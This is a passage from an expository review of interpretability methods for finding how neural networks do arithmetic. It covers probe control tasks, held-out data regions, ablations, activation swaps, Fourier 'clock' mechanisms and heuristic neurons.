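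Selectivity can also be negative when the real task depends on context. Hewitt and Liang found a mild case with a probe trained to predict which other word each word depends on grammatically. With one hidden layer, the probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for probes that predict the length and depth of such grammatical links, because word identity is easy to read from the internal states. Selectivity still rose steadily as the language model trained, while the control scores hardly changed, so the trend was informative despite the negative values.

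Comparisons across languages are riskier. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (Aduah and Meyer, 2025) reports part-of-speech selectivities from −0.82 points for Igbo in one model to 43.13 for isiXhosa in another. IsiXhosa words are long and made of many parts, so more of its test words are probably missing from the training set, which would lower control accuracy and raise selectivity. Comparing models on the same language avoids this problem. For isiXhosa, selectivity ranged from 30.87 in a model not trained on the language to 43.13 in one adapted to it and three related languages.

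Other studies design the control around something other than words that a probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to separate "recovering" from "failed" internal states, taken from different positions in a model's step-by-step reasoning. A probe could do fairly well by recognising the position alone, so one of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. Selectivity, measured in AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation), averaged 0.28 in a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters and 0.26 in a Qwen model with 7 billion. All 50 probes had positive selectivity, so they picked up more than position.

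A control can also show that a high score means little. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), the correct colour of an object was among a probe's top ten answers 82–99% of the time in six models, but the control probes did equally well, presumably because ten guesses cover most common colours.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) uses no control tasks. Its linear probes predict how often a letter occurs in a word, and no word appears in both the training and test sets, so memorising whole words doesn't help. Hewitt and Liang's control would add nothing here, because a probe trained on it would score at chance on unseen words. But for words of several tokens, the probe reads the state at the last token, which different words can share, so it could still learn that words ending in the token "ing" contain at least one "g".

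Barez and colleagues recommend reporting control-task baselines and using the simplest probe that is adequate. They also warn that later parts of a network may never use a property that a probe can read. To test whether the addition network uses its carries, an experimenter has to change the internal state and see whether the sum changes.

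## Finding out which mechanism the network uses

An experimenter who changes a network's internal state needs a prediction about how the output should change, and that depends on how the network might work. A random-output control can't supply one, because it only counts against a lookup table. A network that correctly adds 6 and 7 in binary might use:

- a *symbolic procedure*, which adds the two bits at each place and passes on the carry;
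- *numerical regression*, which computes a value close to 13 from internal quantities for 6 and 7, and turns that value back into bits;
- a collection of *heuristics*, or partial rules, such as "an odd and an even number have an odd sum" and "two numbers below 8 have a sum below 16", each of which favours several answers;
- a *mixture* of one of these with stored answers for some pairs.

Maltoni and Ferrara favour regression, partly because small Transformers can also learn functions such as the sine, whose step-by-step calculation is far more complicated than carrying. This is weak evidence about addition, because a network may handle different tasks in different ways. Transformers can learn symbolic procedures too. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara traced one in a two-layer network that had learned to follow chains of implications. The network finds the rule that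 starts with the current letter, copies that rule's conclusion and repeats.

### Holding out whole regions

In the main binary arithmetic experiment, the held-out pairs were chosen at random, so most had close neighbours in the training set. Maltoni and Ferrara also trained networks without a group of 4,096 neighbouring pairs. In one version, these were neighbours in token space, meaning the pairs whose input bits differ least from 1010101 and 0101010. In the other, they were neighbours in value, meaning all the pairs with both numbers from 32 to 95. The table shows the sequence accuracy on the held-out pairs.

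| Held-out pairs | Addition | Multiplication | Addition, nanoGPT | Multiplication, nanoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | about 100% |
| Neighbours in token space | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Block of values | 93.7% | 94.3% | 82.0% | 80.6% |

Regression is least reliable where it has no nearby data. Leaving out a block of values creates such a gap, but neighbours in token space have scattered values, so a regressor can still estimate them from nearby sums when they are left out. Maltoni and Ferrara therefore take the results as support for regression.

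However, a regressor that had learned the plane A + B would be perfectly accurate in the hole, because addition is linear. The drop in accuracy on addition therefore fits only a regressor that adapts to each region separately.

Leaving out the block also removes some combinations of bits from the training set. The numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly those whose two highest bits differ, so no training pair has two numbers of this kind. A heuristic that reads these four bits together would have no training examples for 4 of its 16 cases. Leaving out neighbours in token space does not completely remove any combination of four bits. We would therefore expect the same pattern from heuristics of this kind as from regression.

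The results count against a symbolic procedure that uses the same carry table at every place, because such a procedure would show no drop. The table has eight rows, one for each combination of two input bits and an incoming carry, and all eight still occur in training at every place where they are possible. But a network that learned each place separately, and worked out the carry from the input and output bits at the previous place, would lack 8 of the 32 combinations it needs for the seventh bit of the sum.

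The size of the mistakes could help distinguish these explanations. If only the seventh bit is wrong, every wrong sum should be off by exactly 64, while a regressor's wrong sums should mostly be off by small amounts. Maltoni and Ferrara report only the share of wrong sums for the block.

An experimenter could also hold out the pairs in which the two *lowest* bits differ in both numbers. This again removes 4,096 pairs and four combinations of bits, but each missing number has close neighbours in value. If accuracy fell as much as it did for the block of values, missing combinations of bits would be the better explanation.

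For multiplication with a random split, about 1.1% of held-out products were wrong and the average error over all held-out products was 1.3, so a wrong product was off by about 120 on average. Flipping one randomly chosen bit out of 14 would change a product by about 1,170 on average. The mistakes are therefore fairly small, as expected if the network is doing regression. But a faulty symbolic procedure could make similar mistakes, because the middle bits of a product are the hardest to work out by hand and are worth 64 or 128.

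Even a typical carrying mistake can have a numerical cause. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues on how large language models do long additions. The models' wrong answers tend to be off by one, which Wen and colleagues attribute to noise that pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits. Such a model would use carries, as a symbolic procedure does, but represent them as continuous quantities, as in regression.

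### Reading and removing the sum

Maltoni and Ferrara also looked for the sum's value inside the network. They took the 128 sums of the form A + A and measured the distance between the network's internal states for each pair of sums. They correlated these distances with the number of differing bits and with the difference in value. In the first decoder layer, the correlation was 0.96 with the bits and 0.25 with the values. In the third layer it was 0.61 with the bits and 0.89 with the values, and in the last it was 0.96 and 0.45. This fits a network that turns bits into values and back. The pattern was much less clear for multiplication.

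The choice of sums weakens this evidence. Doubling a binary number only shifts its bits one place, and no carry depends on an earlier one, so these 128 cases don't test the dependence between carries that makes addition difficult. Heuristics that respond to ranges of numbers would also produce similar internal states for numbers close in value.

Since a correlation doesn't show that the network uses the values, Maltoni and Ferrara removed them:

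1. They trained a linear probe to predict the sum from the state after the third decoder layer. Its typical error was only 0.28.
2. They removed the direction that the probe used, trained a second probe on what was left and removed its direction too.
3. They ran the remaining layers on the altered state. Sequence accuracy on addition fell from 100% to 0.13%.
4. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Accuracy stayed at 100%.

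The later layers evidently depend on something in the removed directions. But those directions encode the answer, so removing them would cause the same collapse with any mechanism that has formed the answer by the third layer. A symbolic procedure could produce a state from which a linear probe can recover the sum, because a sum is a weighted total of its bits (13 = 1 + 4 + 8). The probe may even have recovered the sum more easily from the output bits that the network had already written, since the decoder receives them.

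The control is also easy to pass. The state has several hundred dimensions, so two random directions would carry very little of the information the network uses. Removing directions that encode another strongly represented property would be a harder test.

Copying information from one example into another is more useful than removing it, because we can predict a particular wrong answer instead of just a failure. For example, 6 + 7 and 7 + 7 have the same input bits in the twos place, but only 7 + 7 carries a 1 into it. If the network represents this carry separately, copying it from 7 + 7 into 6 + 7 should change the answer from 13 to 15. A regressor that works with whole values has no carry to copy.

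Attempts to do this in language models have had mixed results. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports interventions on a set of directions trained to capture the carry and on short stretches of the internal state. Neither supported a simple account of how the model performs the carry. As the paper notes, carry information may still be present, since the intervention may have targeted the wrong place.

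Swapping whole numbers has worked better. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma4-12B-it, a language model that also accepts images, on sums and differences from 0 to 99. They found 22 directions in its internal state that largely control the answer. When they replaced the state's coordinates along these directions with those from another problem, the model gave that problem's complete answer in 69–86% of cases.

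Thirteen of the 22 directions barely affect the digit the model is about to write. Swapping only these between two numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, left the first digit unchanged but changed the next digit to match the other number's in 77.6% of cases. The model therefore holds information about the whole answer before it starts writing. This doesn't rule out a symbolic procedure, because one that writes the tens digit first also has to work out the carry from the units beforehand.

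### Addition as rotation

The most complete account of how a trained network adds comes from modular arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer Transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113 and worked out its procedure from the weights. The network places each number on several circles and adds by rotating:

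1. For a frequency $k$, it represents the number $a$ by the sine and cosine of the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.
2. It multiplies the two numbers' cosines and subtracts the product of their sines, which gives the cosine of the combined angle $w_k(a+b)$. A similar identity gives the sine.
3. It gives every possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which has its highest possible value, 1, at the correct answer.
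4. It adds up the scores over all the frequencies it uses.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) uses the smaller example 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. At frequency 1, each step is 30°, as on a clock face, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The next table shows the scores at three frequencies.

| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 5 | Total |
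|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Frequency 1 alone puts the correct answer only 0.13 ahead of its neighbours. With all three frequencies, the lead is 3.

The network for modulo 113 used five frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, so the account predicts that ten directions matter in its last hidden layer. When Nanda and colleagues kept only these ten, the loss halved. Removing them raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability. A weighted sum of the predicted cosines also explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores, and replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas raised the loss by only 3%. These tests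 provide much stronger evidence than removing a direction that encodes the answer, because they test how the network reaches the answer.

Knowing the mechanism also lets researchers detect stored answers in the same network. Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network's scores and measured the loss on the training examples, which they call the *excluded loss*. For the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was fitting its examples without the rotations. Over the next 8,000 epochs, the excluded loss rose while the ordinary training loss stayed flat. The network was gradually replacing stored answers with rotations well before held-out accuracy jumped.

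Maltoni and Ferrara object to calling this an algorithm. They describe it as a numerical approximation that relies on the values of the weights and, unlike a symbolic implementation of the same equations, can't be used for other moduli. The network does need retraining to switch to modulo 97, but a processor that adds eight-bit numbers can't add nine-bit numbers either, and few people would deny that it follows an algorithm. The disagreement is mostly about the word "algorithm", since both sides accept that the network approximates the equations, and this determines how it will behave.

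Networks trained on the same task may not find the same mechanism. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that small changes in a network's width or attention can make it switch from adding the angles of the two points on a circle to averaging the points. Many networks contain several imperfect copies of the averaging method in parallel.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods implement the same, more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each frequency likewise narrows down the answer but doesn't determine it alone. In the table above, frequency 3 gives 2, 6 and 10 the same score, and the other frequencies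 distinguish them. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with up to four layers and for both prime and composite moduli. The general method therefore works for other moduli, though each network's weights are specific to the modulus it was trained on.

### Why a lookup table has no steps to find

Reverse-engineering can also fail. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to explain how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. They isolated five layers with about 50,000 neurons that do the recalling, but couldn't explain how these work. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, they argue that such an explanation may not exist.

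They distinguish *macrofeatures*, which many examples share, from *microfeatures*, which describe a single example or a few closely related ones. "First name is George" is a macrofeature, but it is almost no help in predicting an athlete's sport. If a macrofeature did help, the network could use it on new examples, and the task would no longer be pure memorisation. So a network that only looks up facts has no useful intermediate result such as a carry or an angle. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the only full description of the neuron is a list of its outputs for every athlete.

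If this is right, finding an intermediate result that the network needs is evidence against pure lookup. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence for lookup, because the experimenter may have searched for the wrong thing. Running the same analysis on a network trained on random outputs would help check the method, which would be at fault if it appeared to find carries there too.

The argument doesn't apply fully to mixtures, which the team calls "memorisation with rules of thumb". To form English plurals, for example, a network can usually add an "s", but it has to store exceptions such as "children". Researchers can expect to find the rule inside the network, but not an explanation of how it looks up the exceptions. The rule and the stored exceptions may also overlap. In Du and colleagues' network, stored wrong answers about people's mentors partly depended on the intermediate result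 that the rule uses.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin et al. looked for the arithmetic mechanism in four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. In the range, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8, and of these three only 158 leaves a remainder of 2. The correct answer therefore gets the most support, even though no single neuron computes the difference.

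They tested this account in several ways:

- About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on arithmetic.
- For each operation, they could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic, such as a range, a remainder or a pattern of digits.
- Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on the problems that matched it. Accuracy on other problems fell less.
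- Switching off neurons that matched a particular problem did far more damage than switching off equally many that did not.

Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The model therefore fails because its heuristics are imprecise, not because it has too few of them.

Nikankin et al. acknowledge that they chose the types of heuristic themselves, so the labels may reflect what people find easy to recognise. They also studied models that read several digits as one token, which makes it hard for the models to work digit by digit as people do.

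Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama-3 models use many of the same neurons for sums written in symbols, in code and as word problems. In the later layers, these shared neurons were necessary and nearly sufficient for correct answers. When a model solved a problem in code or words but failed on the same problem in symbols, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures on addition and subtraction. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

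The corrections show that these neurons carry the answer, but not how the model computes it, because both attempts used the same two numbers. The neurons' roles were only partly stable, with an average of 30.6% of them having exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats.

The labels also raise a problem for the theory. For addition written in symbols, almost four fifths of the labels that Naganna and colleagues assigned in Llama-3-8B concern the result, not the two numbers being added. A neuron with such a label needs information about the result. It could detect a range, such as 150 to 180, by adding two rough magnitudes and applying a threshold, but detecting the result's last digit takes more precise information, which the list of heuristics doesn't supply.

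### Circles in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) suggest where this information comes from. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent each number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle of ten, 17 is at 7 and 35 is at 5, so adding the two rotations gives 2, the last digit of 52. The other circles and the line help determine the rest of the sum.

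Replacing GPT-J's representation of a number with this simplified version restored the correct answer's score almost as well as the original representation did. Fitting the same shape to the numbers in a random order, a control similar to random outputs, had no such effect. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles, so they infer the rotation from its inputs and outputs. They also accept that the models may use other methods alongside the rotation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) comes closer to locating that step. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that use such periodic features to compute a sum. But changing the model's answer through these features required a tenfold amplification, so later layers probably use other information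 too.

The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to a remainder is periodic, and one that responds to a range resembles a broad section of the circle of 100. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes Llama-3.1-8B's addition circuit as several parallel computations that are ambiguous alone but together point to one answer. That description would fit either account. The accounts still differ on whether the model first forms a representation of the sum, which its neurons then use, or whether each neuron works from the two numbers separately. The evidence from GPT-J favours a common representation, at least for small sums.

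However, circles are not universal. In Llama3.1-8B, the 11 most circle-like directions accounted for 84% of the effect of swapping numbers, but Juan and colleagues found that they accounted for only 23% in Gemma4-12B-it.

The way a model splits numbers into tokens seems to be one cause of such differences. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that networks trained from scratch develop circles when numbers span several tokens, because each output token is then a sum modulo 1,000. When each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the training algorithm determines which one appears. Modular tasks produce circles more reliably. In *Assign and Add* (2026), which combines modular addition with variables, a neuron matched the theoretical wave for its frequency almost perfectly. Because mechanisms can differ between networks, one found in a particular network needs to be tested again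 in others.

### Which test counts against which candidate

| Test | Result | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out random pairs | high accuracy | a lookup table |
| Hold out a block of values | accuracy drops | a carry procedure that is the same at every place |
| Hold out pairs by their lowest bits | accuracy drops as much as for the block of values | regression as the reason for that drop |
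| Copy a carry from one sum to another | the answer changes by exactly what the carry is worth | regression on whole values |
| Switch off one type of neuron | mainly the matching problems fail | a single procedure that uses the same neurons for every problem |
| Remove the proposed mechanism and score the training examples | accuracy stays high | that mechanism as the main way the network fits those examples |
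| Remove the proposed mechanism and score the training examples | accuracy falls to guessing | stored answers that work without the mechanism |

Maltoni and Ferrara's results for the binary addition network cover only the first two rows. They make a lookup table untenable and a uniform carry procedure unlikely, but regression, heuristics and a carry procedure learned separately for each place remain possible. Regression is a reasonable guess, but the experiments don't favour it over heuristics as clearly as Maltoni and Ferrara suggest.

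A network can also use more than one of the candidate mechanisms. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that heuristics describe well how models compare quantities with different units, but notes that the same model may also use exact computation. An experimenter should therefore measure how much of the network's performance each mechanism explains, as Nanda and colleagues did with the excluded loss.
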